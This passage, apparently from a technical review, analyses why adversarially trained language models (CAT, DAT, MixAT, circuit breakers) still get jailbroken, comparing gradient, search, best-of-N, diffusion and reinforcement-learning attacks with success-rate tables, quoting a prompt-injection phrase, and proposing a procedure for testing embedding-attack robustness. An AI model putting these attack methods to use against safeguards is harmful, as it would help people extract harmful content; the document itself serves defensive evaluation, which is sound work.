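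The effect is somewhat irregular. On a set of emails, removing a quarter of the neurons lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%, and the rate rose sharply, to 76%, only when half were removed. He and colleagues suggest that light pruning may remove noise from the attack's direction. Each test attacked only 100 examples, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the jump after removing half the neurons is far too large for that.

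In these experiments, a poor inner attack left the model vulnerable, and an ordinary GCG test revealed this. That is less dangerous than a degenerate minimum, where the model looks robust but isn't. The method may have made masking harder to learn because it froze the original network and trained only a small added module, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. Training could therefore only slightly change the gradients that the inner attack followed. CAT's LoRA training of the same classifiers used 0.5% to 1% as many parameters as the model, which allows larger changes to the gradients.

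### Five steps against ten

The most direct comparison of different numbers of steps comes from work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that an AI agent reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks as a low-compute way to train Llama 3.1 (8B) to ignore such instructions. They added ten adjustable vectors to the hidden instructions, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". During training, the attack changed these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the instructions. The description gives no limit on how far the vectors could move.

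They tried three positions for the vectors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, measures what the training cost in general ability.

| Position of the vectors | Attack success, five steps | Attack success, ten steps | MMLU-Pro, five steps | MMLU-Pro, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the instructions | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
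| End of the instructions | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

Before any training, the attack success rate was 98.1% and the MMLU-Pro score was 46.5%. Ten steps gave a lower attack success rate than five in every position. The test used 9,160 examples, so a difference such as 3.3% versus 2.2% is too large to come from the choice of examples. A second training run, however, might have produced somewhat different models.

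But the attack behind these percentages was weak. It inserted the instructions into a document in six fixed ways, such as at the start, at the end, or after a fake answer from the model. Some versions added a phrase such as "Oh, never mind, I changed my mind." An attack counted as successful if any of the six worked. None used gradients or adapted to the model's answers, so the test could not have detected a model that resists short embedding attacks but fails against longer ones.

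Results elsewhere in the same paper show that this test is a poor guide to robustness against stronger attacks. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, trains on fixed injections without any search. Only 1.8% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it, but 89.1% of attacks succeeded when Chen and colleagues let a genetic search try up to 800 injections for each example. They then kept Meta-SecAlign's loss but trained on the best of 240 injections that a language model had written against the current model. The fixed attacks succeeded slightly more often against this new defence, at 2.3%, but the genetic search's success rate fell to 29.2%. The test with fixed attacks had therefore ranked the two defences in the wrong order, so a difference of one or two points between five and ten embedding steps can't show which model is more robust.

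The loss of ability makes the comparison even harder. With vectors inserted between sentences, doubling the steps lowered the score on grade-school maths problems from 83.0% to 69.7% and almost halved the MMLU-Pro score. A model that has become worse at following instructions in general will also follow fewer malicious ones. Chen and colleagues dropped embedding attacks because none of the six versions improved on training with fixed text. They used searches over text instead, reasoning that real attackers can supply only text.

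### The missing comparison

No study seems to have trained a language model with inner attacks of several step counts and then tested each version with embedding attacks of several step counts inside the same radius. That comparison exposed the problem in image models. Raina and colleagues varied the inner attack from three to seven steps, but they tested their classifiers with attacks on words and characters. The experiments on Gemma and Llama 3.1 also varied the training attack but tested the models with text.

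Ten-step attacks are still in use. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, with a ten-step embedding attack modelled on that of Xhonneux and colleagues, adding a random start that should make the attack harder to misdirect. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) changes how the training loss weights difficult examples but keeps the same embedding attack. Computing a new loss on the same attack's results won't reveal whether ten steps are too few.

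*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the neighbouring field that studies how models compute, also uses an attack inside a training loop, but tests with a stronger one. The training attack takes three steps on each batch and carries its perturbations over to the next. Training might trap this attack in a poor local solution, which would make the measured loss useless, so the evaluation attack starts afresh on every batch and runs for more steps.

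## Is masking to blame when a trained language model is broken?

Researchers have broken many of the trained language models that once resisted GCG, usually with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. In image classification, that pattern would suggest masking. But language models can fail this way for other reasons, which require different fixes. For example, a longer inner attack during training does little for a model that fails on prompts its training never covered.

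### Four causes of failure

Masking is to blame only if the training attack missed a harmful shift inside the region that training was meant to cover. To show this, a tester has to find such a shift, for example by copying shifts from another model or by searching without gradients. If the same attack finds one when run for more steps, the gradients can't be useless, though they may have pointed the shorter attack in the wrong direction.

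An attack can also succeed from outside the region. A CAT model could withstand every shift within its radius and still answer a reworded request, which usually lies far outside it. To identify this cause, a tester needs to confirm that the successful prompt lies outside the region and that a thorough search inside it finds nothing harmful. A tester can easily check where a text prompt lies, but no one seems to have published such a search for a CAT model.

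Sometimes the search works but the objective is wrong. In one attack on a Gemma model, GCG raised the probability of its target opening above 60%, but the model still continued harmlessly. The way to detect this is to change only the objective.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran that experiment. Their attack maximises the expected harmfulness of the model's own answers. If R(y) is the score, from 0 to 1, that a judge model gives to an answer y, the gradient with respect to the prompt x is

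$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In practice the attack works with up to four answers at a time, including the model's most likely one. It raises the probability of the more harmful answers and lowers that of the less harmful ones. With the rest of GCG's settings unchanged, the success rate on 200 requests rose from 35% to 73% for Llama 3 (8B), and from 2% to 23% for the same model with circuit breakers. The paper's abstract gives 50% for circuit breakers, but that figure covers only requests on which an attack on the original model had succeeded. The same judge guides the attack and scores the result, so some successes may be due to the judge's mistakes.

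Geisler and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlists with random ones on Llama 3. Random shortlists did worse than gradient-based ones whichever objective was used to choose from them, so the gradients carried some information. But random shortlists with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. A tester who saw only that random search had beaten GCG might have suspected masking, even though the main fault was GCG's objective.

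The last cause is drawing too few answers. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, one try will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the number of answers as part of the attack, to be balanced against the effort spent on improving the prompt. A tester can check for this cause by keeping the prompts fixed and drawing more answers. If more of the prompts then produce a harmful answer, the original test drew too few, whether or not the gradients were masked.

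Several causes can be present at once. For example, a new optimiser, a new objective and extra answers have each been part of a successful attack on circuit breakers.

### Random search fails where natural prompts succeed

The most informative comparison for CAT is in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), who tested several versions of Llama 3 (8B) on 100 harmful requests. Two of the versions were trained with methods that combine embedding attacks with attacks on the text itself. One method is their own, distributional adversarial training (DAT). The other is MixAT, which Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) introduced and released in a version that also trains on GCG suffixes.

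The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and tries 1,000 variants. The diffusion attack uses a language model that learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can generate a prompt from an answer, whereas an ordinary language model can only continue a prompt. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, give the diffusion model a harmful answer with 64 blank tokens in front of it. The diffusion model fills the blanks with a prompt that would naturally lead to that answer, without using the target model.

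| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 answers | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
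| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Best-of-N needs no gradients, so masking can't account for the fall in its success rate from 99% to 0%.

The results on the plain requests are evidence against the explanation that too few answers were sampled. If each answer had even a 0.1% chance of being harmful, 1,000 answers would include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, but the CAT model gave none to any of the 100 requests. The diffusion prompts therefore don't exploit a small chance of a harmful answer that is present for any wording.

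None of this rules out masking in the embedding space. Hu and colleagues didn't run an embedding attack on the finished models, so harmful shifts that the training attack misses could still exist. Their version of CAT differs from the original in that it takes 20 steps, drops the loss cut-offs, and sets the radius to ten million, which is too large to limit the attack. Without a meaningful radius to test within, a tester would first have to measure how far 20 steps move the embeddings, then search more thoroughly inside that distance.

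The 88% is also hard to interpret because the diffusion attack gets many attempts at each request, so even a small success rate per prompt can produce a high total. With 2,000 prompts, the number Lüdke and colleagues used in their own tests, one working prompt in a thousand would break about 86% of requests. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand would produce the same figure. The zeros elsewhere in the row show that the judge evidently didn't flag CAT's refusals, but an answer to a vaguely worded prompt is harder to score than a refusal. Lüdke and colleagues got similar overall results with a second judge and a second set of requests, so scoring errors probably don't explain most of the successes.

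### Why "black-box beats white-box" misleads here

A white-box attack on the CAT model succeeded 4% of the time, while a black-box attack succeeded 88% of the time. Athalye and colleagues listed better black-box than white-box results as a warning sign for image classifiers. The sign is sound there because both attackers could change the same pixels by the same amount, so anything the black-box attacker found was also available to the white-box attacker.

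Let W be the set of prompts the white-box attack may produce and B the set the black-box attack may produce. A black-box success at a prompt x shows that the white-box attack missed something only if x belongs to W. This always holds when B ⊆ W, as with two attacks on the same image at the same radius. GCG keeps the request and adds a suffix, while the diffusion model writes the whole prompt, so GCG could not have produced most of the diffusion model's prompts.

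The undefended model shows the same gap. GCG succeeded on 39% of requests and diffusion prompts on 98%, though the model had no adversarial training that could have masked its gradients. Circuit breakers show a similarly suspicious gap, with success rates of 3% for GCG and 56% for best-of-N, but best-of-N was already far ahead of GCG on the original model. Best-of-N also changes the characters of the request, which GCG leaves alone.

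A fairer comparison keeps the allowed changes the same. Lüdke and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the undefended Llama 3 and tried them on three hardened versions of it:

| Model | GCG on the model itself | GCG suffixes from undefended Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 20% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 8% | 7% |
| MixAT with GCG | 1% | 0% |

The direct and transferred attacks both add a suffix to the same request, and the direct attack did at least as well every time. Transferred attacks had done better against the ImageNet model that Tramèr and colleagues studied. Dékány and colleagues also found no advantage for transfer against a CAT version of Llama 3. GCG succeeded on 10% of requests when it attacked the model directly, while suffixes from three other models succeeded on 0%, 0% and 2.5%.

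This is weak evidence against masking. GCG suffixes often transfer badly even to models without adversarial training. On one such model, Phi-4-Mini, direct attacks succeeded 97% of the time and suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded 29% of the time. Transfer attacks could therefore fail to reveal masking.

### What does DAT change?

Hu and colleagues blame the failures on the training prompts. Adversarial training should cover the prompts and harmful answers that occur in natural language, but it uses a fixed list. If the list contains only blunt commands, the model can fail on a polite version of the same request, no matter how good the inner attack is.

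DAT improves the list. For each harmful request in the training set, a diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts that could lead to the harmful answer. Hu and colleagues try them on the target model, keep the 16 that get the most harmful answers, and run CAT on those prompts. The resulting training set has 1,600 prompts.

At least one of the five attacks succeeded on 36% of test requests with DAT, compared with 88% with CAT. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 (14B), the figures were 18% and 93%. On Llama 3, DAT had few side effects beyond those of CAT. The CAT and DAT models both answered 46.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, while the original model answered 66.0%.

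The version trained on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks did well against new diffusion prompts, which broke it on 23% of requests, but best-of-N still broke it on 88%. Adding embedding attacks to the training cut the success rate of best-of-N to 0% and that of GCG from 20% to 8%. The drop for best-of-N is good evidence that training on embedding attacks produces real robustness.

The same ablation also supports the coverage explanation. Better prompts fixed most of the weakness to diffusion prompts with no inner attack at all. If CAT's inner attack had been the main problem, removing it should not have helped. (DAT's 32% is slightly worse than the ablation's 23%, but with 100 requests the difference could be chance.)

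Other experiments varied the training prompts. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per request from one to 16 cut the success rate of new diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. Among models equally willing to answer harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts left 22% of requests vulnerable, while training on the 16 least effective left 61% vulnerable, a worse result than training on a single effective prompt.

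DAT's theory is less convincing than these results. It proves that

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$$

where R_pop is the average worst-case loss over natural prompts and harmful answers, R_diff is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts, M is the largest size the loss can have, and ε_diff measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from natural ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two averages of a loss between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε_diff is well below 1. Hu and colleagues don't estimate it, and for long texts it could easily be close to 1. The proof also uses the exact inner maximum, so it has nothing to say about masking.

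The more practical worry is that DAT trains on the kind of prompt later used to test it. Almost all of its advantage over CAT comes from the diffusion column, and its GCG figure is no better than CAT's. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with models that refuse a request but answer it in the past tense or in another language, but none of the five attacks directly tests either kind of rewording. The 36% is the worst case over those five attacks, and a sixth could raise it, as happened to MixAT.

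The diagnosis suggests which changes to CAT are likely to help with natural prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* gives more weight to the hardest examples in the training set. This may help with prompts like those already in the set, but it can't add the kinds of prompt that are missing.

### MixAT and the wording of requests

MixAT takes its extra prompts from PAP, a method that rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. In half of the training batches, it runs the embedding attack on rewritten requests, and in the other half on plain ones. If 𝓡(x) is the set of rewritings of a request x, the model trains on points of the form

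$$x'+\delta,\qquad x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

so the small regions that CAT covers now also surround differently worded prompts.

Dékány and colleagues tested Llama 3 (8B) on 40 requests. Their results show again that whether attacks use gradients is a poor way to sort them. TAP, like PAIR, has a language model repeatedly revise the request, while the handwritten jailbreaks insert the unchanged request into a ready-made text.

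| Attack | Uses gradients | Rewords the request | Original | CAT | Rewritten requests only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | No | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | No | No | 22.5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | No | No | 82.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| PAP | No | Yes | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TAP | No | Yes | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | No | Yes | 67.5% | 70% | 22.5% | 2.5% |

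CAT stopped AutoDAN and the handwritten jailbreaks almost completely, even though they don't use gradients. The attacks that still worked, PAP, TAP and PAIR, all reword the request. This pattern fits a gap in the training prompts much better than it fits masking. Comparing only GCG with PAIR would suggest masking, because the gradient attack stopped working and the gradient-free one worked as well as ever.

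Training on rewritten requests without embedding attacks had nearly the opposite effect, helping most against rewording and not at all against GCG. MixAT combined the benefits, but it was weaker than CAT against GCG until Dékány and colleagues added some GCG suffixes to the training, which lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5%.

Another sign that CAT models share a gap in coverage is that attacks on one often work on another. Dékány and colleagues tested Llama 3 with prompts that PAIR had generated to break a CAT version of Zephyr. The prompts succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the original Llama 3 and on 45% against its CAT version. TAP's prompts gave almost the same figures. The two CAT models started from different base models, so peculiarities of one model's gradients are an unlikely explanation, but both had learned from the same kind of training prompts.

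These figures are noisy, however, so the contrast between kinds of attack is more reliable than any single entry. When Dékány and colleagues repeated PAIR three times on the same CAT version of Zephyr, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. Hu and colleagues used a different attacker model and a modified form of CAT, and measured only 13% for PAIR on Llama 3, compared with 70% here.

Dékány and colleagues counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded, and reported rates of 82.5% for CAT, 25% for MixAT and 15% for MixAT with GCG. The diffusion attack later broke MixAT with GCG on 77% of requests in tests by Hu and colleagues, and on 88% in tests by Lüdke and colleagues. No other attack in the DAT comparison got above 4%. So the worst-case rate rose by more than 60 points because the tests included a new source of prompts, while older kinds of attack still mostly failed.

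### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest test of language model defences so far. It covers twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, filters, hidden checks and three defences that relied on training. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The paper also makes a claim about why trained defences fail.

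| Trained defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Search guided by a language model | 96%, up from 2% under fixed attacks |

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes a text, receives the defended model's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The attack runs 32 of these sessions for each example and updates the attacker's weights to favour what worked. The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and prompts a language model to improve the promising ones, querying the defended model up to 800 times.

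Meta-SecAlign, a trained version of Llama 3.3 (70B), did slow the search down, but this added only a little extra work for an attacker. Successful searches took a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the original model.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with image classification. They argue that training on precomputed or weak attacks doesn't generalise, and that only optimising attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they never vary the training attack while holding the rest of a defence fixed.

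Two other experiments come closer, and both support the claim about precomputed attacks. When Dékány and colleagues trained a version of MixAT on attacks computed in advance against the original model, the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3, and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr. Chen and colleagues kept Meta-SecAlign's loss but searched for new injections during training, and got a more robust model.

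The claim fits circuit breakers less well. That defence has no inner attack, so we can't tell from its failure what a better inner attack would have achieved. The experiment by Geisler and colleagues suggests that a poor attack objective explains part of the defence's earlier success.

Optimising attacks inside the training loop isn't sufficient either. CAT does that at every update, and natural prompts still broke it 88% of the time. The claim's important qualification is that robustness extends only to the kind of attack used in training, which for CAT is a small shift around a fixed list of prompts.

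The twelve defences did not include CAT or any other method that trains a model against embedding attacks, so the 90% figure may not apply to CAT. The study also provides almost no evidence about masking. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and ran one against only a single defence, RPO, which adds an optimised prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time. They attacked the three trained defences only through text, which shows that those models can be broken but not whether a gradient attack would also have succeeded.

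## How should a defence be tested beyond its training attack?

A developer who tests a model with its own training attack measures the same quantity that training has already lowered. Testing on new prompts shows whether the effect generalises, but masking can generalise just as robustness can. The ResNet-18 that collapsed during FGSM training did well on FGSM-altered test images and failed on every PGD-altered one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that the problem remains even if the training attack was the strongest one known. That attack is probably no longer the strongest after training, because the model has adapted to it in particular.

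### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be stronger, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can.
- An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could replace the whole image.
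- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the allowed region.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate. The larger region contains the smaller one, so every adversarial input in the smaller region is still available.

Whether these signs appear depends on the attack as well as the model. PGD breaks the collapsed ResNet-18 completely, so a tester who ran PGD would probably see none of them. They appear when the tester relies on the weak attack. For example, against a collapsed model, FGSM can succeed more often at a small radius than at a larger one, and transferred images can succeed more often than a white-box one-step attack. For a language model trained with ten embedding steps, the tester should therefore look for the signs in the results of the ten-step attack.

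With language models, a black-box attack that succeeds where a white-box attack fails is a sign of gradient masking only if the white-box attack could have produced the same prompt. An unlimited attack may fail because the model can no longer give the answer, rather than because of masking.

### A masked defence that passes

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, learns how strong the noise should be, and combines this with adversarial training. According to its designers, it shows none of the five signs.

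Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at a radius of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, it had 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with noise in the weights. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy model's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had made the model less robust while appearing to add almost ten points. The demonstration is slightly less direct because they relied on the designers' report for the five checks and didn't repeat them on their own models.

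This defence probably didn't show the usual signs because its masking was mild. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way on average, so an attack with many steps still works better than one with a single step, and a larger radius still helps the attacker. The noise may also have weakened the inner attack during training, as seems to have happened with thermometer encoding and ME-Net. A weaker inner attack would tend to raise accuracy on unaltered images and lower real robustness, and here accuracy rose from 78.12% to 82.02% while real robustness fell.

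### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to tune anything. It runs four attacks and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs:

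$$\text{loss} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here z_right is the raw output for the right class, z_wrong is the largest output for any wrong class, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest of all the outputs. If the three largest outputs are 5, 3 and 1, and the 5 is for the right class, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the outputs by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, so enlarging a model's outputs can't defeat this attack. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

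The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that move the model's output scores towards a wrong answer.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to test models whose misleading gradients can make the other three attacks fail. On a k-winners-take-all network that classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, FAB didn't reduce accuracy at all. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together left 18.50% accuracy, which still overstated the network's robustness, since the custom attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero.

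None of the component attacks would have been enough alone. Across 49 models, the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind the best attack on the same model, Square Attack up to 70, and FAB up to 59. The attack using the scale-free loss was the most reliable, at most 12 points behind.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, as a minimum test for new defences, but it can miss adversarial examples that a tailored attack finds. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses (2021)* presents a tool that tailors an attack to each defence by searching over components of earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. This somewhat weakens the earlier argument by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks,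 though people still had to invent the components.

### When AutoAttack reports 91%

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end against PGD with a tiny learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. They combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for each prediction.

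The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255, for classifiers that had already had some adversarial training. The last column uses images made to fool the classifier without its front end.

| | No attack | AutoAttack, gradient attacks only | AutoAttack with Square Attack | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

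Square Attack exposed the masking in the single model but failed against the ensemble, presumably because it compares the scores before and after each change, and in an ensemble those scores may come from different networks. AutoAttack's gradient attacks can average over this randomness, but the front end misdirects their gradients. The combined defence therefore blocked attacks that could have overcome either part alone.

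The ensemble that scored about 91% still had 18.2% accuracy under the adaptive attack. The near-zero results came from ensembles of classifiers without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the best of these scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet, but they fell to 5%, 3% and 0% under an attack that ignored the front end when computing gradients. AutoAttack warns users when a model is random, but the version it recommends uses only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack.

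Randomness alone didn't make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. On ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, AutoAttack gave accuracies slightly below the members' average under PGD, as it should.

This result is also a reason for caution about multi-step training, despite its reassuring record. The front end is an ordinary differentiable network with a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow, so the masking must be in its learned weights. Evidently, freezing most of a network doesn't stop the trained part from learning to mask gradients. CAT also freezes most of a language model and trains small added matrices against a multi-step attack, though the analogy is loose because these matrices are spread through the model instead of sitting in front of it.

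### Testing the attack

When an attack fails, a tester can check whether it would have found an adversarial input if one existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), describes a way to do this. They keep every layer of the model except the last. For a given image, they sample some points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Every edge point is now an adversarial input for the modified model, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original. They also try the same number of random points, to check that these inputs aren't too easy to find.

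Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences those evaluations covered, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the original model's adversarial inputs may be harder to find than the planted ones.

The check should also work on language models. The tester would shift the prompt's embeddings instead of pixels, and train a two-class layer on the hidden state after the last prompt token to separate small shifts from shifts at the full radius. The attack would then have to find a shift that the new layer classifies as full-radius.

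### A procedure for a model trained with ten embedding steps

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model with CAT, using a ten-step attack at a known radius. The tester first runs that attack on new requests as a baseline. At every step, the tester records the loss on the harmful target, the distance of each embedding from its original, and the model's answer. The tester wants to know how far the loss can fall, because this attack is meant to lower the loss on its target, whereas image attacks are usually meant to raise the loss.

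The next test is a longer attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and say that attacks on images often need 100 or 1,000 steps. If an attack finds a harmful shift within the radius in 1,000 steps but not in ten, the inner attack was too weak. Running ten larger steps can help explain why. If that also succeeds, the original attack couldn't move far enough, and if it fails, the model's gradients may have pointed in the wrong direction.

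An attack's loss can level off even when a higher loss is reachable. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, often at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reaches. The tester therefore needs to try several step sizes, or one that shrinks during the attack. It also helps to compare signed and unsigned updates, because if only signed updates succeed, the gradients are probably just small.

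Random starts test whether the model has learned to misdirect attacks that follow one particular path. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starts. If the attack fails from the unshifted prompt, where the training attack began, but succeeds from random points nearby, then there are harmful shifts that the usual path misses.

The tester should also try radii below and above the one used in training. The attack should succeed more often as the radius grows. If it succeeds more often at a smaller radius than at a larger one, it is missing changes available to it at the larger radius, perhaps because the model has overfitted to one distance. Checking how far the final images are from the originals guards against mistakes in the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack in stages, and a bug measured each stage's limit from the previous result instead of the original image, so k stages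 could change a pixel by k times the radius.

Temperature rescaling takes little extra work. The tester fits a temperature on ordinary text, as Raina and colleagues recommend for classifiers, then attacks the rescaled model and tries the resulting shifts on the original. If these work much better than shifts found by attacking the original directly, the scale of the outputs was obstructing the attack. Overconfidence shouldn't stop an attack that raises a target's probability, so the more likely cause would be rounding in the software. Repeating a few attacks in 32-bit arithmetic would help confirm this.

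Trying other target answers can help when the attack's loss is a poor guide to success, a fault that better optimisation cannot fix. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in many evaluations, where even a perfect search for the best loss would not have fooled the model. Aiming at several targets has also helped with images. Auto-PGD left one CIFAR-10 model with 48.96% accuracy when it accepted any wrong class, and 37.29% when it targeted nine wrong classes in turn. For a chat model, the tester would try different compliant openings and some full answers as targets. If only a new target works, the original objective was at fault and the result provides little evidence about masking.

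If training left the embedding table unchanged, the fairest test for masking is to transfer shifts from the original model. The tester attacks the original model at the same radius as the direct attack on the trained model, then applies the resulting shifts to the trained model. The direct attack could have produced any of these shifts, so if they succeed where it failed, it missed shifts it should have found. If they also fail, that shows little about masking, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

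Random search allows the same inference but is inefficient here, because a 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding gives it 81,920 numbers to vary. Its failure to find an attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If it finds one that the gradient attack missed, that is strong evidence that the gradients are masked or that the gradient attack was poor.

Finally, the tester draws many answers, say 100, from each of the strongest shifts, in case the earlier tests drew too few.

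The embedding tests check whether training made the model robust to perturbations within the radius used in training. They do not replace testing with text attacks, which are the real threat for most chat services.

### What would it cost?

An embedding attack of 1,000 steps takes 2,000 passes. Trying every combination of settings on every request would be wasteful. A small pilot can find the best settings first, as in this illustrative plan:

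| Part of the test | Requests | Work per request | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: signed and unsigned, three step sizes, ten starts | 20 | 60 runs | 2.4 million |
| Main test with the best settings, ten starts | 300 | 10 runs | 6.0 million |
| Four other radii, five starts each | 50 | 20 runs | 2.0 million |
| Five other targets, two starts each | 100 | 10 runs | 2.0 million |
| Transfer from the original model, ten starts | 100 | 10 runs | 2.0 million |
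| Random search | 20 | 100,000 queries | 2.0 million |

The plan takes 16.4 million passes in total, about 70 times as many as CAT's whole training run. A 500-step GCG attack takes 257,000 passes per request, so the same total would cover only 64 requests with GCG. At the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured when training Mistral-7B with CAT, the plan would take about two days on one GPU. This estimate leaves out temperature rescaling, the planted-input check and the sampled answers. Sampling 100 answers for each of 300 requests produces 30,000 answers, which a judge model has to score.

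### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*AdversariaLLM* already provides tools for much of this. It includes an embedding attack with adjustable limits, which the four other toolboxes in its comparison lack. By default, it tests the model at every step of an attack instead of only the last, which shows whether success was still rising when the attack stopped. It can also sample many answers per prompt, and it counts the computation for finding a prompt separately from the computation for sampling answers. The separate counts matter when comparing GCG, which uses most of its computation to find the prompt, with best-of-N, which uses most of it to sample answers.

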